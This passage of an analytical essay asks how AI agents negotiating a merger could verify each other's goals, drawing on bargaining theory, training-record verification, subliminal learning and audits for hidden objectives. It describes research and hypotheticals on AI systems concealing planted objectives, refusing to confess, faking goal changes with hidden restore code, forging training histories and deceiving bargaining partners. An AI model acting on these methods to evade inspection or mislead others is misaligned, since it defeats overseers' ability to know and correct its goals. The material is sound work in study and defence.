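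Sharing code can also undermine conditional disclosure, because A may be able to read B's private information in the code before meeting B's conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy code separate from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report to the originals only what the devices decide and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything that the other agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. The agents would not need an arbitrator, but they would have to trust the box, and each would still need to know that the other had supplied a true copy.

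Joint construction avoids much of this difficulty, because A watches the successor being built and doesn't need to verify what program B is running. One sceptic replied that this only moves the problem, since B could secretly build a second agent. Handing over resources limits that danger, because a hidden agent can do little if the successor controls everything B owned. A would then have to check what B owns, which may be easier than checking B's code.

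But joint construction doesn't settle whose goals go into the successor. To find out whether B supplied its real utility function, A has to examine the original B, and so faces the faked-code problem again.

### Proving facts about code and facts about goals

Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, and have a computer check the proof. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input. Researchers have proved that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification requires, though the work took about 20 person-years.

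Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. The designers of a successor could require, for instance, that it always choose the available plan with the highest value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ by its own forecasts. If they kept the design simple enough, they might be able to prove that the code meets this requirement.

Proving that u₂ is what B really wants is different from proving that B's code never crashes. If B's code had a distinct part that scored outcomes, and B always chose the action with the best expected score, A could ask for a proof of that and then read the scores. But if B is a neural network, its code mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers learned in training. A proof that this code never crashes would not show which goals those numbers encode. So even if better verification tools made joint construction much safer, A might still have to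 trust what B says about its goals.

### Whether there is a utility function to read

One objection to Dai's argument that AIs could merge easily is that they may not have explicit utility functions. Even if an advanced AI behaves as though it maximises one, the function may be spread through a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs would not need to write it down, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and build a successor that optimises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to bargain over the weights.

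Dai also considered that an AI's values might be too entangled with the rest of its network to separate. Dai expected AIs with separable values to outcompete such an AI because they could merge and coordinate better. This assumes that an AI with separable values can be nearly as capable, a possibility Dai raised without offering evidence.

In a later discussion, a sceptic compared AIs that read each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, because both would need far better methods of interpretation than anyone has. A defender of merging answered that self-improving AIs will probably end up with explicit utility functions, because a stable statement of their values protects them from drift and manipulation. The defender added that AIs could negotiate a successor's values even without such functions, though AIs with simple goals, like paperclip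 maximisers, would find it easier. Even if they can, an agent that can't state its goals exactly will find it hard to prove them to anyone else.

Researchers have started to test whether the preferences of language models fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, to account for chance and the order of the options. Their default method compares about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

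They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time. If its preferences are coherent, utilities fitted to some of its choices should predict the others. For GPT-4o they did so with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with the models' general ability, and the largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested.

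The Nash solution depends on how each side values lotteries, as well as how it ranks outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also found that in more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the theory requires. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted preferences little better than chance in a model with one billion parameters, but in one with 70 billion they did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. This is some evidence that large models represent the value of outcomes internally in a form that an outsider could read.

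Those internal values may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave each model writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could vary their effort.

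A merged agent that maximised such a model's measured utilities might therefore pursue something the model never worked for. The experiment shows that a consistent set of answers is weak evidence of a goal that guides behaviour in general. It doesn't rule out that the preferences have some influence, since developers train these models to do good work whatever the reward, and Zhou and Ackerman cite research in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused.

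Also, a model that makes coherent choices may still give inconsistent numbers when asked to put values on things. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much a given person would pay for various items. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. The models' answers often broke such rules, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgments about someone else's tastes, so they are weak evidence about the models' own goals. But they are a reason to be cautious about asking a model for a utility function directly and using its figures in a bargain.

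Unlike B in a merger, the models in these experiments had nothing to gain from misstating their preferences. B could answer thousands of forced choices according to a false utility function, and its answers would look coherent. Probes don't necessarily solve this. Mazeika and colleagues trained theirs to predict the models' own answers, so a probe trained on B's false answers might learn the false utility function.

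Even an accurate reading describes an agent only at the time of the measurement. Mazeika and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to give a small open model the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. An inspector who measured the model afterwards would find its new preferences rather than its original ones.

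## When an agent changes its goals before the talks begin

Even if A can read B's present goals perfectly, B can get the better deal that a lie would have brought without lying. Before the talks, B builds a successor that really values matter at 0.79 and energy at 0.21, hands it everything and shuts down. A inspects the successor and finds that it has almost the same tastes as A. The Nash solution then gives the successor the same bundle that B would have got by falsely claiming 0.79. By B's original utility function, that bundle is worth 0.87, compared with 0.8 if B had kept its goals and reported them honestly. B could also rewrite its own utility function instead of building a successor.

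The same holds for any rule that computes the outcome from the two utility functions alone. If B can reach an outcome by reporting a false function, it can also reach it by building a successor that has that function and reports it honestly. B therefore has no reason to do either under a strategyproof rule such as random dictatorship, but it can gain from both under the Nash solution. So if B can change its goals before inspection, using inspection in place of a wasteful strategyproof rule brings back the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

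Inspection can even help B by making its successor's demand credible. A would hardly believe an agent that merely claimed to regard every division but one as a disaster, but by inspecting the successor, A may be able to see that it really does.

Changing goals before the talks has two of the same drawbacks as lying. It backfires if the successor turns out to place a higher value on matter than A does, and the merged agent keeps the successor's preferences permanently.

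### Sending someone else to bargain

Similarly, a representative who is hard to satisfy can win more than the person they represent could, provided that person can't step in and settle for less. Thomas Schelling discussed delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (Kirstein, 2009) calls the canonical work on manipulating what each side gets if talks fail.

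Kirstein works this out for two parties who divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. If they bargain directly, each gets 50 cents. Now one of them, the principal, appoints a representative who will receive a fraction α of whatever they win, or a bonus β if the talks fail. The representative gains αφ − β from winning φ, so the Nash solution maximises (αφ − β)(1 − φ), which gives

φ = (α + β) / 2α

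With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the representative wins 75 cents and the principal keeps 67.5 cents. With β at 0.1, the representative wins the whole dollar and the principal keeps 90 cents. The principal never pays the bonus, because the talks succeed. A later paper, *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024), finds that the representative's bargaining skill plays no role in the best contract, so the gain comes entirely from what the representative wants.

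The other side must be able to see the contract, and the principal must be unable to revoke it. An AI that shuts down after building its successor easily meets the second condition. It also doesn't have to pay the successor. B could build a successor that shares its tastes for matter and energy but values failed talks as much as an outcome worth 0.7. The original B would then get 0.85, the same as if it had lied about its disagreement point.

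A can build a successor too. Jones, in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studies two parties who each choose a negotiator. In the main case, each party appoints a negotiator whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties' tastes are identical. Both often end up worse off than if they had represented themselves.

How bad the result is depends partly on who is in charge if the talks fail. In a model by Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, two countries send representatives to bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared good, such as lower carbon emissions. If the countries would take back control after a failure, both still do better than without talks, although at least one does worse than if both had negotiated directly. If the representatives would stay in control, each country picks one who cares less about the shared good, because this makes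 failure worse for the other country. Both countries can then end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. An AI that hands everything to its successor before the talks has chosen this second arrangement.

A principal may also fail to convey exactly what it wants. *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993) models principals who give their representatives imperfect instructions, and the representatives sometimes fail to agree. AIs that shape their successors by training could have the same problem. If B aims for a value of 0.79 and the training produces 0.81, B loses most of what it would have got by being honest.

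### Goals that evolve because others can see them

Goals can also shift in this way without anyone planning it. Economists have studied which preferences survive in model populations where agents with higher payoffs multiply. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined symmetric games with a limited number of actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. When agents can see each other's preferences, a population whose members care only about their own payoffs is unstable if its outcome is worse than the best symmetric one. Agents that truly prefer to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else can invade a population of defectors. If preferences are completely hidden, caring only about one's own payoffs is stable.

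In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) prove a much more general result. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every kind of distortion in a player's goals, some amount of the distortion raises the player's true payoff. This is because a player already choosing its best action loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. The opponent's response to that change usually affects the player's payoff more, and the player can make this effect favourable by distorting its goals in the right direction.

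Their main example can be read as a contest between two firms. Each chooses an output x and earns x(α − x − by), where y is the other firm's output. With α at 100 and b at 0.5, two unbiased firms each produce 40 and earn 1,600. If one firm overestimates the return on each unit by 5.4 and the other can see this, the first produces about 43, the second cuts back to 39, and the first earns 1,607. Evolution therefore favours overconfidence in both. The population settles at a bias of about 5.3, where each firm earns 1,551, less than if both were unbiased.

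Heifetz and colleagues also vary how often the firms observe each other's preferences. If they do so in only half of their encounters, the bias settles at 2.6. The bias disappears only if the firms never observe each other's preferences, or if neither firm's output affects the other. So an agent can gain by changing its goals even when inspection is fairly poor. When faking a bias is possible but lowers a player's payoff, the population ends up with a real bias and also exaggerates it.

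The theorem doesn't apply directly to the division of matter and energy. It assumes that small changes have small, smooth effects, but the frontier in this case has a corner, so B gains nothing until it raises its successor's value for matter above 0.5.

Most of these models require the other side to be able to observe the new goals. *Strategic Delegation and Centralised Climate Policy*, a 2017 draft on emissions treaties, attributes the incentive to send a representative with different preferences entirely to that ability. Lamprecht and Thum describe an exception, in which the party responding to an offer gains from a representative whose decision rule is opaque. B might therefore benefit from hiding its goals as well as from displaying new ones, although A could refuse to deal with a successor whose goals it can't observe.

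### The case that an AI would rewrite itself

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Theorists usually expect such an AI to protect its goals. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and would normally reject it. Miller and colleagues argue that a change sometimes passes this test because other agents will treat the AI better afterwards. Steve Omohundro noted in 2008 that an agent might add a taste for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers.

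In Miller and colleagues' bargaining example, two agents must split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below $80 almost unbearable will probably get its $80, because the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. Two agents of this kind would both leave with nothing. They conclude that it is very uncertain how an AI would alter itself for negotiations.

The argument holds only if the AI cares how others treat it, which an AI far more powerful than everyone else would not. Two AIs considering a merger clearly do. Others must also be able to see at least part of the AI's utility function. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show their code, let an agreed program read the code and reveal only the utility function, or rewrite themselves to be easier to read. An AI's actions would also reveal some of its goals.

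For current AI systems, this second condition is the weaker one. Fine-tuning can alter a model's measured preferences, but given Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, an inspector who saw B's new preferences would still have to show that B acts on them.

The AI would also rather fake a change than make one, since a real change will sometimes lead it to act against its old goals. Miller and colleagues point out that it might hide a program that later restores the old utility function. This trick has little value in a merger, because the merged agent receives the utility function that B's successor disclosed, and if A helps to build the merged agent, A can check that it contains no such program. B would therefore have to leave behind an agent that permanently has the new goals.

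An AI could make bargaining easier by rewriting itself to hate lying, and once others knew that this was possible, they would distrust an AI that had not done it. Miller and colleagues show why an AI might still decline. In their example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one that knows it is strong will leave, and one that is unsure will only raid the fields. If the AI can't lie, the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so the AI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker stays unsure and always raids the fields, which may be a smaller loss on average.

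The whole argument also assumes that A will respond to the goals B's successor has now, and ignore why it has them.

### Bargaining with the original goals

In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor proposed dropping that assumption. Under this proposal, if an agent's creator has different goals, or the agent has modified its own goals, others should bargain with it as though it had its creator's utility function or its own earlier one.

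Under this rule, A applies the Nash solution to B's original values of 0.2 for matter and 0.8 for energy, whatever B's successor wants. A gets the matter and the successor gets the energy. That outcome is worth 0.8 to the original B, the same as if it had not built a successor. Because any successor would receive the same bundle, B gains nothing by giving its successor different goals, and it risks having the merged agent make bad choices later. B does best to build a successor that shares its goals or to negotiate directly.

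This works only if A applies the rule even when that leaves A worse off. B might build a successor that would rather have no deal than accept less than all the energy and 99% of the matter. A could then take 1% of the matter, worth 0.008 to it, or get nothing. B will build the successor if it expects A to give in, but if B knows that A will refuse, building it would leave B with nothing too. A therefore has to commit to the rule, and B has to know about the commitment before it builds anything. If B commits first, A's rule comes too late to deter it.

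In a gentler policy from the same discussion, A accepts an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other side would have done better by being fair. The 99% demand is worth 0.998 to the original B, so A accepts it slightly less than 80% of the time, and B expects slightly less than the fair 0.8. The successor that assigns matter a value of 0.79 makes a milder demand, which A accepts about 91% of the time. If A has misjudged B's original goals, it has about a 9% chance of losing a good deal, which it would lose for certain by refusing outright.

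Goals can also change for innocent reasons, and then the rule may waste value. Suppose B once valued matter at 0.8, as A does, but now sincerely values energy at 0.8. The rule uses the original goals, so it gives each agent half of each resource, worth 0.5. Under their present goals, A could take all the matter and B all the energy, and each would get 0.8.

The parties can recover this loss by starting from the division based on original goals and then making any trade that both now want. This doesn't bring back the incentive to change goals strategically. The starting division is Pareto-optimal for A and the original B, so any trade that makes A better off must make things worse by B's original goals. B would have no reason to build a successor just to make such trades.

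### Which goals are the original ones

Checking the goals of an agent's immediate creator is not enough. B could build a successor with the goals it wants A to see, and that successor could build an exact copy of itself. The copy's creator would then have the distorted goals too, so A would have to look further back.

If A goes back too far, it may undo changes that were never meant to exploit anyone. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that at first wants only paperclips. Its programmers consider shutting it down, so it changes its utility function to give their wishes equal weight, and later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole. If another AI treated it as a pure paperclip maximiser when bargaining, the wishes of the people it had made these concessions to would no longer count. Earlier mergers cause a similar problem. Suppose two AIs have merged and now negotiate with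 a third over one unit of energy, which each of the three original AIs values in proportion to the amount. The Nash solution gives the merged agent half if it counts as one party, and two thirds if it counts as two.

Since the rule exists to remove an incentive, A could look back only as far as the last goals that nobody had chosen to gain an advantage in later bargaining. Changes made before that point can't be attempts to get more out of A. But an AI that expects to negotiate with somebody eventually could make itself stubborn years before it hears of A.

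The problem is harder when a developer chooses the agent's goals. Suppose a company mainly wants energy but trains B from the start to value matter at 0.79. B has never modified itself, and the larger share is fair by its original goals, but the company gains as the original B did when it built a successor. In delegation terms, the company is the principal and B is its representative, so A should bargain on the basis of what the company wants. Otherwise, every developer has a reason to train agents with the kind of strategically chosen goals that the rule forbids agents to adopt later.

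Treating the developer as the party makes sense when the developer benefits from the deal. If B has escaped the company's control and pursues its own ends, the company gains nothing from satisfying B's preferences, so A has little reason to substitute the company's. Many cases will fall between these two. A company might train B to negotiate well for its customers without thinking of a merger, or keep whichever versions of B get the best deals. As in the evolutionary models, B's goals would then shift towards those that bargain well, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

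A company's preferences are also harder to pin down than a simple paperclip maximiser's, and they may have a strategic origin too. The economist Robert Frank argued that human emotions can serve as commitments, partly because signs such as blushing are hard to fake. If so, evolution may have shaped some human desires through their effect on other people. A can't remove every such influence. It only needs to reach whoever could have given B different goals in the hope of a better deal, which requires evidence about how B acquired its goals.

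## Checking goals against training history

If A can't rely on B's present goals because B may have changed them for the talks, A needs evidence of how B came to be. In a LessWrong discussion of this problem, one contributor was mainly interested in AIs that could read each other's entire past, including their predecessors. The contributor imagined French and Russian AIs as good at deduction as Sherlock Holmes. In this scenario, the AIs still run on human hardware in human institutions, which constantly leak information, and attackers have the advantage over defenders. Each AI can therefore work out in great detail how the other came about, and can see logs of the other's thinking, including from when it was building a successor.

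If B had built a successor that assigns matter a value of 0.79, A would find the original B and its reasons in the logs. Another participant expected existing bargaining theory to be good enough for agents with this much insight if they tried to bargain well.

The French and Russian AIs gather the evidence themselves, so neither has to trust what the other hands over. AIs with better security would have to share their training histories (records of the predecessors, data, code and steps that produced a model) voluntarily, and could forge them. A can use B's training history to determine what B originally wanted only if B's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) came from the recorded training, the record is complete, and A can infer goals from it.

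### Matching a model to its training record

Without precautions, a false record is easy to produce. B could claim that its finished weights were the random numbers it started from, and that training barely changed them. It could also construct artificial data that pushes the weights wherever it wants. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a set of checks against such tricks. B and A would use them as follows:

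1. B computes a hash of its training data, a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The hash determines B's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. B trains and saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights, at regular intervals.
3. B gives A the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. A recomputes the hash and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
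5. A tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of training on the data that B says came just before it.
6. A looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, and repeats the training for any stretch that looks suspicious.

Because of the hash, B can't pick the weights it wants and then search for innocent data that would lead to them. Every change to the data would give training a new random start and a new data order.

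The fifth step exploits the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. A model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a text d as

M(d) = average loss on text held back from training − loss on d

and find that M jumps most at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d. If B invents a checkpoint by averaging two others, the jump is missing. If B splices two training runs together, the model after the join shows no memory of the data before it.

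The new checks use about 1.3% of the original training computation when A samples 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to a billion, all far smaller than today's leading models. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

Data that B adds secretly is harder to catch, because A can't test for memorisation of a text it has never seen. Repeating the training would reveal the addition, since A would arrive at different weights, but it takes as much compute as the original training. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints. If B tampered with one and left no visible sign, A could repeat three at random, using a sixth of the compute of the whole run, and would have a one-in-six chance of catching it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks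 would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places.

B may need to add only a modest amount of data. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), training on 8,747 examples raised how often a model chose Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. A could concentrate its checks on the end of the run, where later training has the least chance to undo what B added. The checks also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody can fix the data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to shape how models behave, so the checks miss a stage of training that probably matters a great deal for goals.

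### Proofs that keep the training secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove how it was trained, B would first publish commitments to its data and weights, which fix their values without revealing them. B would then turn every calculation in the training run into equations and prove that the committed values satisfy them. A could check the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data.

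Proving a training run takes too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months, and each step of a large language model involves far more calculation.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how a finished model scores on test questions. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the questions, so B couldn't adjust its weights to suit them. The developer then proves the committed model's score. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. However, the proof would show only how the finished B responds, so a B with strategically altered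 goals could pass without cheating.

Chips could also keep records of training. A chip with a built-in secret key could regularly compute a hash of the weights in its memory, sign the hash and store it. An inspector would later compare the signed hashes with the checkpoints in B's record. B couldn't invent a training run afterwards unless it had extracted the key or tampered with the chip. But the records cover only the chips that have this feature and that A knows about, so B might have done some of its training on other chips.

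Hashes, commitments and signatures depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. *zkDL* (2023), a system for proving the training of neural networks, uses Pedersen commitments, which are binding only if nobody can efficiently compute certain discrete logarithms. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and they don't affect the newer post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST.

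The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show that any proof of training is unsafe. But if the assumption behind a proof fails, B could forge the proof, so it is no longer evidence. In a negotiation between AIs, the one better at mathematics might discover such a weakness and keep it secret. The proof would then protect A least when B is the better mathematician, which is also when A has most reason to fear B.

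### What the record may leave out

If B's starting weights are random numbers generated from a hash of its training data, no earlier version of B can be hidden in them. An earlier model may still have influenced B through the data.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They fine-tune a "student," a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats.

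Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarises Cloud's theoretical result that, under this condition, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore also give the student one of the teacher's preferences.

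The same method can also change what a model does, which matters more than its preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated at chess by hacking the game. Students trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names, so number sequences can transmit even a habit that depends on the prompt.

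Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues produced it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole network, and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the opening instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the original 8.9%.

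Tang and colleagues also varied how closely teacher and student were related. When both started as the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen. Text by B's predecessors is therefore a greater risk to A than text by unrelated models. Starting each new version of B from random weights would probably make this transfer much weaker, but B would have to repeat all its training every time.

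A model can pass traits to another by grading its outputs, without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored once by another model, still picked up a hidden trait from that model. A would therefore need the histories of every model that wrote training data for B or graded its work, and of the models that did the same for them.

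Even those histories might not be enough. The cat-loving teacher got its preference from a prompt, so its own training record would show no sign of it. A would also need the instructions each teacher had when it produced the data. Tang and colleagues add that a teacher's measured preference doesn't fully determine what it passes on. When they placed statements of the preference at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but transmitted much less of the bias.

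Changes to the weights after the recorded training are easier to rule out. A can hash the weights it inspected and compare the result with a hash of the weights B supplies for the merger. But an AI agent usually also has instructions, stored memories and tools, which can change its behaviour without altering the weights. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post on how AIs might make believable promises, also warns that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before making itself easy to inspect.

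A training record also doesn't show the developer's motives. Suppose B's developer included data that taught B to value matter. A can see the data, but not whether the developer chose it to win better deals or because its customers needed matter. To find out, A would need the developer's internal discussions, which the French and Russian AIs could get from leaks. Few developers would hand these over, and one that planned a deception would have kept them off the record.

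### Inferring goals from the data

Even if A has a complete and genuine record, it may learn little about the resulting goals from reading the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, human reviewers and language models removed everything that looked related to Reagan or the other targets. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected a bias in what was left.

Wang and colleagues had more success with the model that was about to be trained. They ran it on the data, averaged its internal activity, and added that average back while the model answered questions about its favourites. This takes about a fifth as much computing time as training. The table shows how often the model named each target.

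| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast got the direction of change right for three of the four targets, although Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. The forecast badly underestimated the change for Reagan. A needs to know the size of a change as well as its direction, because under the Nash solution A loses nothing from a rise in B's value for matter until that value passes 0.5.

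Better filters may help with innocuous-looking data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and prevents subliminal transfer without harming task performance. It also shows the effect in eight new tasks, so number lists are not the only carrier. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the carrier was ordinary text paraphrased by a biased model. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 when the text contradicted it. The paper concludes that filtering for content is insufficient, but that tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it may still work.

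Goals can also generalise in ways that nobody could predict from the training data, because several goals may fit the same rewards. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end and ignored it. From the training record, the agent would have seemed to want coins. Similarly, if B had trained only in places where matter and energy occurred together, its rewards would be consistent with valuing either one. Nief and colleagues also mention emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model misbehave much more broadly.

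A can also use the checkpoints in the record, which are earlier versions of B that A can run, question and compare, each with the next. A could locate the point where B's preferences shifted, then repeat the training from there without the suspicious data and measure the resulting model's goals. This would be expensive, but it would let A estimate the goals B would have had without interference. The accuracy of the estimate would be limited by A's methods for measuring a model's goals.

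### Searching finished models for hidden goals

Researchers have tested such methods on models with goals they planted themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams tried to discover the hidden objective. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result supports the case for openness, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

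Teams of people can play this game only once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. The models had also learned not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete.

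The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received explicit penalties for confessing. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but slightly worsened the investigator's results on models trained more strongly against confessing.

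Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did a little better by training models to describe their own behaviour. They made hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on that made every version report its own. They then attached the add-on to models with unknown behaviours. On the AuditBench models, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best method in their tests.

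They also tested the add-on with a replica of the model from Marks's game. The replica admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours they checked for, up from 2 without the add-on, but it never stated the objective behind them. That would be a serious gap in a merger, because the successor will face choices that nobody foresaw, and a list of B's habits wouldn't show what B wants in them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) comes closer by giving the model a second, honest persona that can draw on the model's internal states. This persona detected the cheating and identified the bias that the model was exploiting.

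The search is harder when a model inherits a goal from its base version. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours in models that had acquired them after the add-on's training and in models whose base version already had them. The models reported the newly acquired behaviours in 22% and 26% of their answers, but the inherited ones in only 8% and 10%. If a developer planted a strategic goal before creating the base model that A starts from, A would be less likely to find it.

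Inspecting the finished model may not reveal some traits at all. Madl transferred sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, from a teacher model to a student through data, after removing every marker of agreement and correction from the training signal. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy, and four kinds of audit missed it. Madl concludes that knowing a model's origins is the best protection against such traits. A therefore needs to inspect both B and its training history, since some things show up in only one of them.

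### Reading the network without its history

Some people think a sufficiently capable AI could do without most of the training record. It would understand B's network well enough to see what B wants, just as a skilled programmer can understand a program without knowing how its author wrote it.

Some evidence supports this. Shenoy and colleagues tested the add-on on nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. Their training data was either harmless or encrypted, so an auditor might have found nothing wrong with it, but the add-on exposed seven of the nine models at least once. Its accuracy on another set of hidden behaviours rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. A network may also retain traces of its training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others, who compared a model's internal activity before and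 after fine-tuning and could often infer what the fine-tuning had been about.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* is more doubtful about how well AIs could understand each other. Humans, with about 86 billion neurons, still can't fully explain the behaviour of a roundworm with 302. A much more capable AI might be just as puzzled by a large network, and would then have to judge another agent's honesty partly from its origins and history. The post also suggests that AIs trained by different methods may understand each other less well than humans do, because humans share an evolutionary past.

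The comparison with the worm is too pessimistic in one respect. A would have B's exact weights and could run as many copies as it liked, changing one thing at a time, whereas biologists can't measure the strength of every connection in a living worm or restore it to an earlier state. The experiments with hidden behaviours, however, may be too encouraging because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than goals that emerged gradually over a whole training run.

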